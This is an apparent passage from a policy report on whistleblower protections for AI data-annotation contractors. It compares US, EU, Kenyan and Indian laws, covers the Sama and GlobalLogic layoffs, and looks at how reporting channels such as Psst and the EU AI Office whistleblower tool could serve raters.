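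Google replied that it wasn't the workers' employer and that it audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google may be right about who signed the contracts, but it didn't say whether it had cut the budget for the work or asked for fewer raters.

The layoffs have plausible business reasons. The workforce had already been shrinking, and internal documents seen by Wired suggested that GlobalLogic was using raters to train a system that could rate answers automatically. A company replacing raters with software will dismiss many people who never complained, but it could also use a large layoff to get rid of the few who did.

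The two complaints therefore depend on individual facts, such as whether managers knew what the worker had said and whether they kept comparable colleagues who had stayed quiet. The Guardian's investigation appeared in September, so the August dismissals can't have been a response to its publication, though GlobalLogic might have heard about the interviews beforehand.

No decision on either complaint appears to be public. For most of 2025, the board lacked the quorum it needs to decide cases, but its regional offices could still investigate. Complaints can also end in a settlement or withdrawal that attracts no attention.

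### The end of Sama's contract with Meta

On 16 April 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi. The announcement came 48 days after the Swedish newspapers published annotators' accounts of footage from Meta's glasses. According to Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* (2026), Meta had formally notified Sama that it was ending the work in Nairobi, and talks to save the jobs had failed. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reported that most of the employees worked on the Meta contract.

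The Next Web reported that the workers got six days' notice. Sama said it was complying with section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act. That section allows an employer to pay a month's wages instead of giving a month's notice, so the short notice wasn't necessarily unlawful.

Meta said Sama "don't meet our standards" but didn't specify which standards or when it had made that judgement. Sama said nobody had told it of any failure and that it was "surprised and disappointed". Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was punishing workers for talking to reporters and that the standards it meant were "standards of secrecy". Meta didn't respond to that allegation.

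The timing shows that the disclosures came before the redundancies, and makes it reasonable to suspect a connection, but Meta had several possible motives:

- It may have wanted to punish the workers or warn others.
- It may have concluded that Sama couldn't keep users' footage confidential. The disclosures would then have led to the redundancies without Meta intending to punish anyone.
- It may have needed fewer people, because it was giving more of its content enforcement to AI, although labelling footage from the glasses is different work.
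- It may have wanted to distance itself from legal trouble in Kenya. Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* links the redundancies to years of court scrutiny and accuses Meta of walking away instead of correcting the harm.

Meta's explanation would be more convincing if Meta produced an audit from before 27 February that identified a problem at Sama. Wambalo's explanation would gain support if Meta had moved the same work to a vendor with similar safeguards, or if internal messages mentioned the interviews. Sama's denial is useful evidence but not neutral, because Sama could lose other clients if it admitted failing to meet Meta's standards.

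Most of the 1,108 people who lost their jobs can't have been sources for the story. The Swedish reporters are said to have interviewed more than 30 Sama employees, equivalent to about 3 per cent of that total, and some of their sources had already left the company. This makes the redundancies look less like a targeted reprisal, but it doesn't rule out retaliation, since a client that wanted to discourage leaks might find it effective to punish the sources' colleagues too. Workers at other vendors don't know Meta's motive either, and many will reasonably conclude that talking to a reporter could lead to a whole office losing its jobs, even if Meta had decided to leave before the story appeared.

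Some former workers have since taken their evidence to court. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports that the 30 claimants gave the judge links to a dozen pieces of sexual content to show what their work involved. That work covered both moderation and footage from the glasses. The claim averages 120 million shillings a person. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November the Oversight Lab renewed its call for compensation and for tighter rules on outsourcing.

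## Which contractors the law protects when they report

When an annotation contractor reports a company, the vendor may end the contractor's work, and a company may sue the contractor for breaking an NDA. Whistleblower laws address the first risk by forbidding retaliation and giving the worker a claim for lost pay or reinstatement. Other rules address the second by limiting how companies can enforce NDAs. Some workers have only one of these protections. For example, a self-employed rater in the United States can often pass a trade secret to a regulator without legal liability, but have no remedy if they lose their platform account for doing so.

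The table shows how the main whistleblower laws treat people who report. All are in force except the proposed federal act.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | After retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Suspected violations of law | Authorities, supervisors, colleagues able to investigate | Damages, penalty of up to $10,000 |
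| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks, violations of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, supervisors, some colleagues | Court orders, damages, legal fees |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees and individual contractors | Violations of law, serious dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
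| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses, neglected dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, the self-employed, subcontractors' staff | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | Internal channels, authorities, sometimes the public | Remedies under national law |
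| Kenya's Access to Information Act, section 16 | People who learn something in confidence through a job or contract | Violations of law, dangers to public health or safety | Authorities, or others if it serves the public interest | Unclear |

### California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Vensure's *California Enacts New Safety and Disclose Requirements for AI Systems*. It regulates "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its whistleblower rules protect only a "covered employee", defined in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model.

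A rater who scores a chatbot's tone clearly doesn't fit this definition. A vendor's employee who tests whether a model will help make a nerve agent comes closer, because the job is arguably to assess that kind of risk. But SB 53 bars only frontier developers from retaliating. The vendor normally isn't one, so a tester fired by the vendor would have to show that the AI company was also responsible.

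The report must also concern a danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with certain weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Harm to thousands of people, one at a time, from a chatbot's bad medical advice wouldn't qualify. A covered employee can report a danger before any harm occurs, because the text covers dangers arising from a "foreseeable" risk, although San Francisco Public Press reported that the law protects reports only after harm has occurred.

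Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, is more useful to vendors' employees. It covers every employee and doesn't require that the employer be the one who broke the law. SB 53 leaves it intact, including for employees who aren't in safety roles. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a large frontier developer now breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. If the framework commits the company to training its model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but the project instructions tell raters to reward detailed answers, a vendor's employee in California would have good reason to suspect a violation and could report it to the Attorney General.

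Independent contractors can't use either law. LawAI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are employees. California's general test for employment helps them, because a company has to prove, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. A vendor that sells labelled data would find that hard to prove about the people who label it. However, some professions, including law, are exempt from the test. A court would also have to find that a rater was an employee before it considered the retaliation.

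### New York

Section 740 of New York's labor law has protected independent contractors since January 2022. It covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI notes that a danger to a single person can qualify, while SB 53's threshold is more than 50 people.

The reported policy or practice must be the employer's. A client's rule arguably also becomes the vendor's practice when the vendor applies it, but a rater who criticises only what the client does with the finished model has a weaker case. Workers must also normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before they go to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger.

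San Francisco Public Press reported that New York will rely on its existing law to define whistleblowers under the RAISE Act, which regulates large AI developers and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Federal limits on secrecy

Federal law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) protects contractors, like anyone else, from liability under trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects them when they include the secret in a court filing under seal. The section counts contractors and consultants as employees, so an employer that leaves notice of the immunity out of its confidentiality agreement with one of them can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from that worker under the federal trade secrets act.

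This immunity doesn't stop a vendor from ending the work, and it covers trade secret claims but not every claim for breach of contract. It also doesn't apply to reports of practices that are harmful but lawful. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that it doesn't cover disclosures to the media either.

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, forbids anyone to obstruct any individual who wants to tell the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce an NDA. In July 2024 OpenAI employees cited the rule in a complaint alleging that company agreements required them to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. A rater could rely on the rule if, for example, a listed company told investors that doctors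 checked its chatbot's medical answers but, in its instructions, assigned the job to people with no medical training.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects the jobs of employees who report suspected investor fraud. In Lawson v. FMR (2014), the Supreme Court held that this protection extends to employees of a public company's private contractors and subcontractors. A GlobalLogic employee who reported suspected fraud by Google's parent company might therefore have a claim against GlobalLogic. But few complaints about project instructions concern investor fraud.

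The National Labor Relations Act is the main protection for workers who report on pay and working conditions. It lets employees act together and, in many cases, talk to the press, but it excludes independent contractors. GlobalLogic's employees could complain to the labour board about alleged retaliation, while a rater classified as self-employed would first have to dispute that classification.

Even employees can lose this protection if they criticise the product without connecting it to their work. In a 1953 case involving the broadcaster Jefferson Standard, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its television programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Raters who together tell a newspaper that three minutes is too short to check a drug dose therefore have a better claim than raters who only call the chatbot dangerous.

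### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would protect self-employed raters nationwide. It covers current and former independent contractors, who couldn't sign away its protections in an NDA or an arbitration clause.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed protections nearly identical to the bill's as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It credits the amendment with extending protection to contractors, although the original bill already did so. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate's had cleared committee. Neither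 the original bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December.

The bill would protect workers who report a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want to remove the words about responding, because an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. Those words would be a particular problem for raters, who rarely find out what a client did about a danger. The bill would protect a rater whose reasonable belief turned out to be wrong, but the rater would still need some basis for believing the client had responded badly.

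The bill defines an employer as whoever pays the worker. GlobalLogic's raters would have a claim against the firm that pays them, but probably not against Google, even if Google had asked for their removal. The bill also protects internal reports only if they go to someone who works for the employer. A rater who wrote to Google's safety team instead of a GlobalLogic manager might therefore have no protection for that message, though a letter to Congress would be protected.

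Gitau and colleagues identify a similar gap for researchers at outside organisations that test AI models. They propose covering anyone who gets access to a company's non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also count an organisation as an employer if its contract lets it influence that person's work. These changes would probably help many raters too, since their projects often involve unreleased models.

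A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, under the procedure that aviation whistleblowers use. That procedure can be very slow. The investigation of a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, took nearly four years, according to Wilson and colleagues. The bill would let workers go to federal court if the secretary hadn't decided within 180 days. It would also double back pay, so someone who lost six months' work could recover a year's pay, plus interest. A gig worker with irregular hours would find the loss harder to prove.

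Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a rival draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. Sayidali and colleagues note that this draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections. If Congress passed it, SB 53's protections could lapse, but section 1102.5 would probably survive because it isn't specific to AI.

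### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers far more kinds of worker than SB 53. Article 4 includes the self-employed and anyone working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. A rater hired through a staffing agency to work for an AI company's vendor can therefore qualify. To be protected, a worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information they report is true.

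The retaliation that the directive forbids includes cancelling a contract for services and refusing to renew a temporary contract, the most likely ways for a vendor to get rid of a contractor. Once a worker shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the company has to prove that it acted for other reasons. A company also can't enforce an NDA against a worker who qualifies for protection and reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

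The directive is narrower about what workers can report. It covers only breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety, consumer protection and personal data. A reviewer who saw intimate footage that a company had no right to process could therefore report it under the directive. Article 87 of the AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable, extends the directive to breaches of that Act. But the AI Act has few rules about what a chatbot may say, so many worrying project instructions don't breach it.

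Member states can offer more protection. Under Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act, workers can report a danger to any individual's health or safety, whether or not it breaks a law and wherever it occurs.

The directive protects European workers who disclose information publicly, including to the press, if they have already reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months. They can go public sooner if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success.

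Neither the directive nor Article 87 expressly requires the reporter to live in the EU. An annotator in Nairobi who works for a European company's supplier could argue that the wording of Article 4 covers them. But any remedy has to come from a member state's law and courts, which probably would not cover a Kenyan vendor's dismissal of someone in Kenya. The annotator would have a stronger argument if a European parent company, such as Teleperformance in France, had ordered the dismissal, but that argument seems to be untested.

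The annotator could still send information to European regulators. Article 85 of the AI Act allows any person to complain to a national market surveillance authority about a breach, and the EU AI Office has its own reporting tool, but neither guarantees that the annotator will keep the job.

### Kenya and India

Kenya had no general whistleblower law at the end of 2025, although Parliament had considered several bills. Its anti-corruption laws protect people who report bribery, but they offer little protection to a contractor who leaks a rating rule.

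Section 16 of the Access to Information Act of 2016 is more promising. It forbids anyone to penalise a person, in a job or under a contract, for disclosing information obtained in confidence if the disclosure is in the public interest. The subjects it lists include violations of law and dangers to public health and safety. The section treats reports to law enforcement or an appropriate public body as in the public interest. It doesn't exclude other recipients, so a worker who went to a newspaper could argue for protection. However, the Act mainly governs access to records held by public bodies, and it is uncertain how a court would apply section 16 to a private vendor.

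Kenya's Employment Act protects employees who complain against their employer, unless the complaint is irresponsible and without foundation. Compensation for unfair dismissal is limited to 12 months' wages, or 720,000 shillings for a moderator earning 60,000 shillings a month. The Act doesn't cover genuinely self-employed annotators.

India, another large source of data workers, gives them even less protection. Parliament passed a Whistle Blowers Protection Act in 2014, but the government hadn't brought it into force by the end of 2025, and the act concerns corruption and abuse of power by public servants. Indian company law requires listed companies and some others to let directors and employees report concerns and to protect them from victimisation. Neither law would normally protect a freelance annotator working for a foreign AI company.

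Wealth doesn't fully explain why legal protection differs from place to place. Ghana's Whistleblower Act of 2006 covers dangers to an individual's health or safety and isn't limited to employees, so on paper it is broader than California's laws.

### The same instruction in four places

Suppose an AI company sends its vendors a new rule that raters must stop marking an answer as unsafe if it repeats a dangerous medical claim the user made first. Four workers see the rule and believe it will get people hurt.

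Whether the law protects the workers depends partly on what else they know. In one version of the case, the rule is harmful but legal. In the other, the company advertises that human reviewers reject dangerous medical advice, which gives the workers reason to suspect illegal advertising. The table shows whether the law would protect each worker's livelihood.

| Worker | Reports the lawful practice to an authority | Reports suspected false advertising to an authority | Gives the rule to a newspaper |
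|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's employee in California | No | Yes, under section 1102.5 | No |
| Self-employed US rater | In a few states, such as New York | In a few states, such as New York | No |
| Subcontractor's employee in Ireland | Yes, under Irish law | Yes, under Irish law and the directive | Only if the conditions for going public are met |
| Annotator in Nairobi | Perhaps, under section 16 | Perhaps, under section 16 | Perhaps, if a court finds a public interest |

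The Californian employee's protection depends almost entirely on the advertisement. SB 53 doesn't help, because the employee isn't responsible for critical safety incidents and the danger isn't catastrophic as the statute defines it. Someone in this position should look for a possible violation before reporting, perhaps with a lawyer. The trade secret immunity allows them to show the lawyer the rule.

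The self-employed rater could also give the rule to an official as evidence of false advertising without being liable for revealing a trade secret. That immunity wouldn't cover a report of the lawful practice, even in New York. If Congress passed the federal bill, the rater would gain job protection in every state for reporting either version, as long as they reasonably believed the company had failed to respond to a substantial danger.

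The Irish employee has the strongest position. They can report the danger without identifying a broken law, and a court can order temporary relief while a dismissal claim continues. Compensation can reach five years' pay. Going straight to a newspaper would be riskier, because a court might decide that the danger wasn't imminent and that the regulator would have acted.

The annotator in Nairobi may have a good legal argument but few means of pursuing it. Motaung is still waiting for a ruling on his dismissal, and a migrant worker may have to leave Kenya before a court decides.

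All of these workers have less protection if the client retaliates by cancelling the vendor's whole contract. Their colleagues would lose their jobs too, as Sama's employees did when Meta left, whatever Meta's reason for leaving. The EU directive covers colleagues who are connected with the person who reported and might suffer retaliation at work. The American laws in the first table offer no comparable protection to someone who only worked in the same office.

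### Whether to cover contractors

California's legislators could have included contractors in SB 53. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, describes a trade-off: covering contractors could make companies more accountable, but it would also cost more, because developers might need extra reporting channels and legal frameworks. San Francisco Public Press wrote that the panel behind the report recommended covering contractors, but the report recommends neither choice. It does suggest that policymakers consider protecting reports of risky conduct that breaks a company's own policy but no law.

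Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists their removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that covering too many people would increase the number who might use the protections unfairly. He also said his group took companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, replied that the broadest definition is always the most protective, including for people affected by the technology.

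The cost argument is strongest for internal reporting channels. SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously and to send them monthly updates on the investigation. If one in a hundred contractors reported on an OpenAI project with ten thousand of them, the company would have to run 100 investigations and write 100 updates a month. But a legislature could forbid retaliation against all contractors without giving them all access to that channel. The ban alone would cost much less, though companies would still have to defend against some unfounded claims.

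Trade secrets are a weaker reason to exclude contractors, because a law can protect reports to authorities without protecting leaks to competitors or the press. Wilson and colleagues recommend this approach, which the federal bill also takes. They found few examples of whistleblowers who had revealed trade secrets.

LawAI sees some benefit in protecting mainly safety staff, because they can judge risks better and so are likely to make better-informed reports. Raters see only part of the process, and some would report harmless rules, but safety staff can't report a rule they have never seen. If Anthropic really didn't know about Surge's list of approved websites, only people who worked for Surge could have reported it.

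## How reporting routes for data workers could work

Legal protection does little for a rater who doesn't know whom to tell. A reporting route is an organised way to pass a worker's information to someone who can check it or act on it. The people running a complete route would receive the report, protect the worker's identity, offer legal advice, look for similar reports, check the claim, pass it to a body that can demand records, and tell the worker what happened. No existing route seems to provide all of this for annotation contractors, but several provide parts of it well.

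### The American aviation scheme

One of the longest-running confidential reporting schemes grew out of a safety warning that didn't reach other airlines. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

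The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. Reporters give their name and telephone number on a detachable strip so that NASA's analysts can ring with questions. The analysts then return the strip with a date stamp, keep no copy, and remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a misleading chart, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

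Pilots have a selfish reason to take part, because the FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if they reported it within ten days. The stamped strip proves when they reported it. The scheme has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Its effect on the number of crashes is hard to separate from the effects of better aircraft and training. NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how often something happens, because people choose whether to report.

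A reporting scheme for raters could use a neutral intermediary, as the one for pilots does, but it couldn't offer the same protection from penalties as an incentive, because a rater who reports a bad instruction has usually broken no rule. Removing names would also protect raters less than pilots. Thousands of pilots use the same airport, so a report about its runway signs doesn't reveal who wrote it, but the instructions for a small project may have gone to only 40 people.

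### Taking in a report safely

Some intake forms ask for information that annotation contractors don't have, such as the name of the AI company. A form for contractors should instead ask for the project's nickname, the vendor, the date and wording of the instruction being reported, and roughly how many people received it.

Language can also be a barrier. The EU AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, has a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to AI developers, including contractors. Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). These include English, which many annotators in Kenya, India and the Philippines can write, but not Arabic, so a Syrian annotator who writes only Arabic can't use the tool.

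Workers may be identified through the computer they use to report. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Psst, a nonprofit that helps insiders in technology companies and government, asks people whether they are on a work device before they submit anything and explains how to switch to a personal one. That advice doesn't suit freelancers who annotate on their own laptops, because those laptops may run the vendor's monitoring software.

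Companies can also use leaked information to narrow down who leaked it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, describes how OpenAI's security team gave a version of ChatGPT access to staff emails and Slack messages. The team used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the press. A vendor could more simply give each team a slightly different wording of the same rule, so that a leaked copy would point to one team. A reporting route should therefore avoid sending a worker's exact text back to the company.

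The people who receive a report need to know that it comes from a real insider. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built tools for this with Psst. The lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* describes a tool that gives the worker a unique code disguised as a grocery list. The worker emails the list from a company account, and the email's cryptographic signature proves that the sender has an address there. Another tool confirms that a LinkedIn profile has a verified company email without collecting the person's name.

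Both tools are designed for workers with a company email address, which many annotation contractors don't have. A GlobalLogic rater may have one from GlobalLogic but not from Google, and a freelancer on Outlier may log in with a private account. The lab could probably adapt its method, since emails from a vendor to its workers often have signatures too. A signed payment notice would show that the vendor had paid someone, but not which project they had worked on.

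Workers need legal advice before they hand over a document, because copying it may be riskier than describing it. Psst asks people who want to be contacted to confirm that they are seeking legal advice, so that lawyer-client confidentiality covers what they submit. AIWI refers insiders to lawyers who work for free. But a lawyer in California can't tell an annotator in Nairobi how a Kenyan court would read the Access to Information Act, so a reporting route for data workers would need partners in the countries where they live.

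### Matching one report with another

Psst's digital safe is meant to spare workers from speaking up alone. It keeps a report encrypted until a set number of other reports arrive about the same company and kind of problem, such as fraud or AI safety, then releases them together. In the lab's prototype, several independent servers each hold fragments of the encrypted report, so no single server can open it early. Jennifer Gibson, Psst's co-founder, told TIME that the aim was to automate the matching so that "even I don't see it unless there's a match".

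People can also send a report straight to Psst's lawyers, or store it privately with a date stamp in case they want to act later. According to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, Psst received about 100 requests for help in its first year, including 55 submissions to a test version of the safe. Most people wanted to talk to a lawyer immediately. The matching system had found at least one match, which is too few to show how well it works.

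A match is much more likely on a large project. Suppose that 200 raters receive a worrying instruction and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least two reports is about 60 per cent. If the safe requires three, the chance falls to 32 per cent. On a project with only 20 raters, the chance of at least two reports is less than 2 per cent, so a worker who waits for a match will probably never get one.

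Matches are even less likely when the client's identity is hidden. If half of the 200 raters would name the vendor and the other half the AI company, and the safe treats these as different companies, the chance of two matching reports falls from 60 per cent to 46 per cent. Psst could reduce this problem by recording which vendors work for which clients and by matching project nicknames. It could also let workers choose a date on which a lawyer will read their report even if there is no match.

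Reports can also match because the workers heard the same rumour, so once the reports are released, someone has to ask each worker separately how they learned of the instruction.

### Checking the claim and demanding records

A nonprofit can compare a leaked instruction with a published policy and look for a later version, but it can't order a company to hand over anything. The report has to reach a regulator or a court for that. It can easily stall at this stage if it goes to the wrong office or the regulator has too few staff to read it properly.

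The AI Office's whistleblower tool sends reports directly to a body with legal powers. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to say within 14 whether the case is its responsibility, and to report on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page says that people can answer questions through a secure inbox while staying anonymous. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three staff members receive all reports and that people outside the EU can use the tool. AIWI thinks the design is strong, but it advised the office on the design and acknowledges that it can't verify the protections in practice.

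A worker could easily pick the wrong form. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is open to the public, but it excludes complaints about the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, which are the duties most relevant to a rater's instructions. It also requires a name and contact details, so a rater who used it for such a complaint would give up their anonymity for nothing.

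The office has another channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that a company accused through this channel can get access to the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing a case. Before giving their names to any regulator, workers should ask whether the accused company can see the file and how long their personal data will be kept.

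Data protection authorities are the natural place to report the mishandling of users' chats or footage. Under the GDPR, they can order a company to hand over information and inspect its premises. Workers have a formal right to complain about the use of their own data, as Outlier's workers did through noyb, but a reviewer who has seen a stranger's private video can normally only send a tip, which the authority doesn't have to pursue. Thomas le Bonniec complained to regulators about Siri more than five years before prosecutors in Paris opened an investigation in October 2025. The prosecutors were responding to a French human rights group's criminal complaint, which drew on his testimony.

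### Company hotlines and worker associations

An AI company's own hotline could be the fastest route, because the company already has the records and can withdraw a bad rule the same day. But vendors' workers often can't tell whether they may use the client's hotline. The EU Whistleblower Directive requires organisations with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel for their own workers, and lets them choose whether to open it to contractors and suppliers' staff. By July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of six leading AI developers to have published its internal whistleblowing policy, so vendors' workers mostly couldn't check whether the other developers' policies covered them.

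A report to a vendor's hotline may never reach the AI company, because the vendor may not have written the rule at issue and could lose business by questioning it. The company could solve this by printing its own safety team's address on every set of project instructions and forbidding vendors to penalise anyone who uses it.

Worker associations can reach people who have never heard of the AI Office. Annotators in Nairobi launched Kenya's Data Labelers Association in January 2025. Such a group knows the local vendors and can ask colleagues whether a project existed. Kenya's constitution allows an association to go to court in its members' interest, so it could also bring a case without making one worker its public face. But a vendor looking for a leaker could use its membership list, and such groups usually have little money for lawyers or secure technology.

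| Route | Can contractors use it? | Identity | Legal advice | Matching | Power to demand records | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's hotline | If the company allows it | Depends on its policy | Not independent | Company may notice patterns | Company already has them | Within three months under EU rules |
| Psst | Yes | Can stay hidden | Yes | Yes | No | From its lawyers |
| AIWI | Yes, if they work on AI | Can stay hidden | Refers people to lawyers | No | No | Advice only |
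| EU AI Office's tool | Yes, worldwide | Can stay hidden | On the reporting process | None announced | Yes | Within three to six months |
| EU data protection authority | Yes, for personal data | Formal complaints need a name | General guidance | None announced | Yes | For formal complaints |
| Worker association | Usually members | Known to the association | If it has partners | Informal | No | Direct |

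None of these routes covers every step, so the most practical arrangement is probably to combine them in sequence. A worker association could take the report in the worker's language, a group like Psst could protect the worker's identity and look for matching reports, and a regulator could demand the records. Each handover risks exposing the worker or losing the report, which is a reason to keep handovers to a minimum.

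### New duties in European law

The EU has adopted two laws that could fill some of the gaps, but neither is fully working yet. *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), often called the supply-chain directive, requires large companies to look for human rights and environmental harm among their suppliers. After amendments in February 2026, it covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above 1.5 billion euros. It also covers foreign companies with turnover above 1.5 billion euros in the EU, which should include Google and Meta.

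These companies will have to accept complaints from people who are or might be affected by such harm, and from unions that represent workers in the supply chain. People who complain can ask for follow-up, get reasons for the company's decision and, if the harm is severe, meet its representatives. The company must also provide a way to report problems anonymously or confidentially, including for people who only have information about a problem. The supply chain includes work on the "development of the product or the service", so it probably covers annotation.

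Workers can also go to a national supervisory authority without complaining to the company first. The authority can require information from the company, investigate it, and impose fines. National law must cap these fines at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The authority must tell the worker the result and give its reasons.

The rules on who can complain are broader than the rules on what they can complain about. An annotator could report starvation wages or trauma, and probably an invasion of users' privacy, but a rule that makes a chatbot less accurate isn't normally a human rights violation. According to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026), member states have until 26 July 2028 to pass the necessary laws, and companies won't have to comply until a year later.

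Under one provision, a company that considers suspending work with a supplier over harm it couldn't stop must first assess whether suspension would be clearly worse for the people affected than continuing. If it suspends the work, it must give reasonable notice and try to limit the damage. This rule might have helped the 1,108 people at Sama, although a client could avoid it by ending the contract for commercial reasons.

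The EU's 2024 platform-work directive covers platforms that organise work through an app or website. A recital in the text published by the Council of the EU makes clear that this includes work done entirely online, so the directive could apply to annotators in Europe who work through platforms such as Outlier. Its duty to provide "effective reporting channels" is part of the rules on health and safety, especially violence and harassment, and covers only people the law treats as employees.

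Article 20 of the EU Platform Work Directive may matter more for disclosures. It requires platforms to let all their workers, including the self-employed, contact each other and their representatives privately, and forbids platforms to monitor these conversations. Workers who have never met could then find out whether others received the same instruction. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing Article 20 of the EU Platform Work Directive* calls the article "little-discussed" and notes that labour inspectorates, courts and data protection authorities might all be responsible for enforcing the directive. Unless governments decide which of them handles complaints about monitored messages, workers may be sent from one to another.

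Courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information, in cases about the Platform Work Directive. In retaliation cases, the platform has to prove it had another reason for closing an account, as under the Whistleblower Directive. But this protects workers for using their rights under the Platform Work Directive, such as challenging an automated suspension, not for reporting a dangerous rating rule.

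Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and only four of the 27 did so (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) names three of them, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). In the other 23 countries, workers generally can't use the directive itself to sue a private platform and have to wait for their governments to implement it.

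### Evidence from earlier whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of these designs. Beri and Baker picked 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit, and one on Wikipedia. The cases range from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews and press reports.

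Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually went to someone outside it. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation. The ranges reflect cases with missing information. At least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act on their report, which suggests that feedback matters almost as much as secrecy.

Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any fine, as the SEC does at rates of 10 to 30 per cent. Their cases offer limited support for this. Money was a motive in 27 per cent of the cases and moral concern in at least 87 per cent, but only four people had used a process that could have paid them. The recommendation rests more on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record than on these cases.

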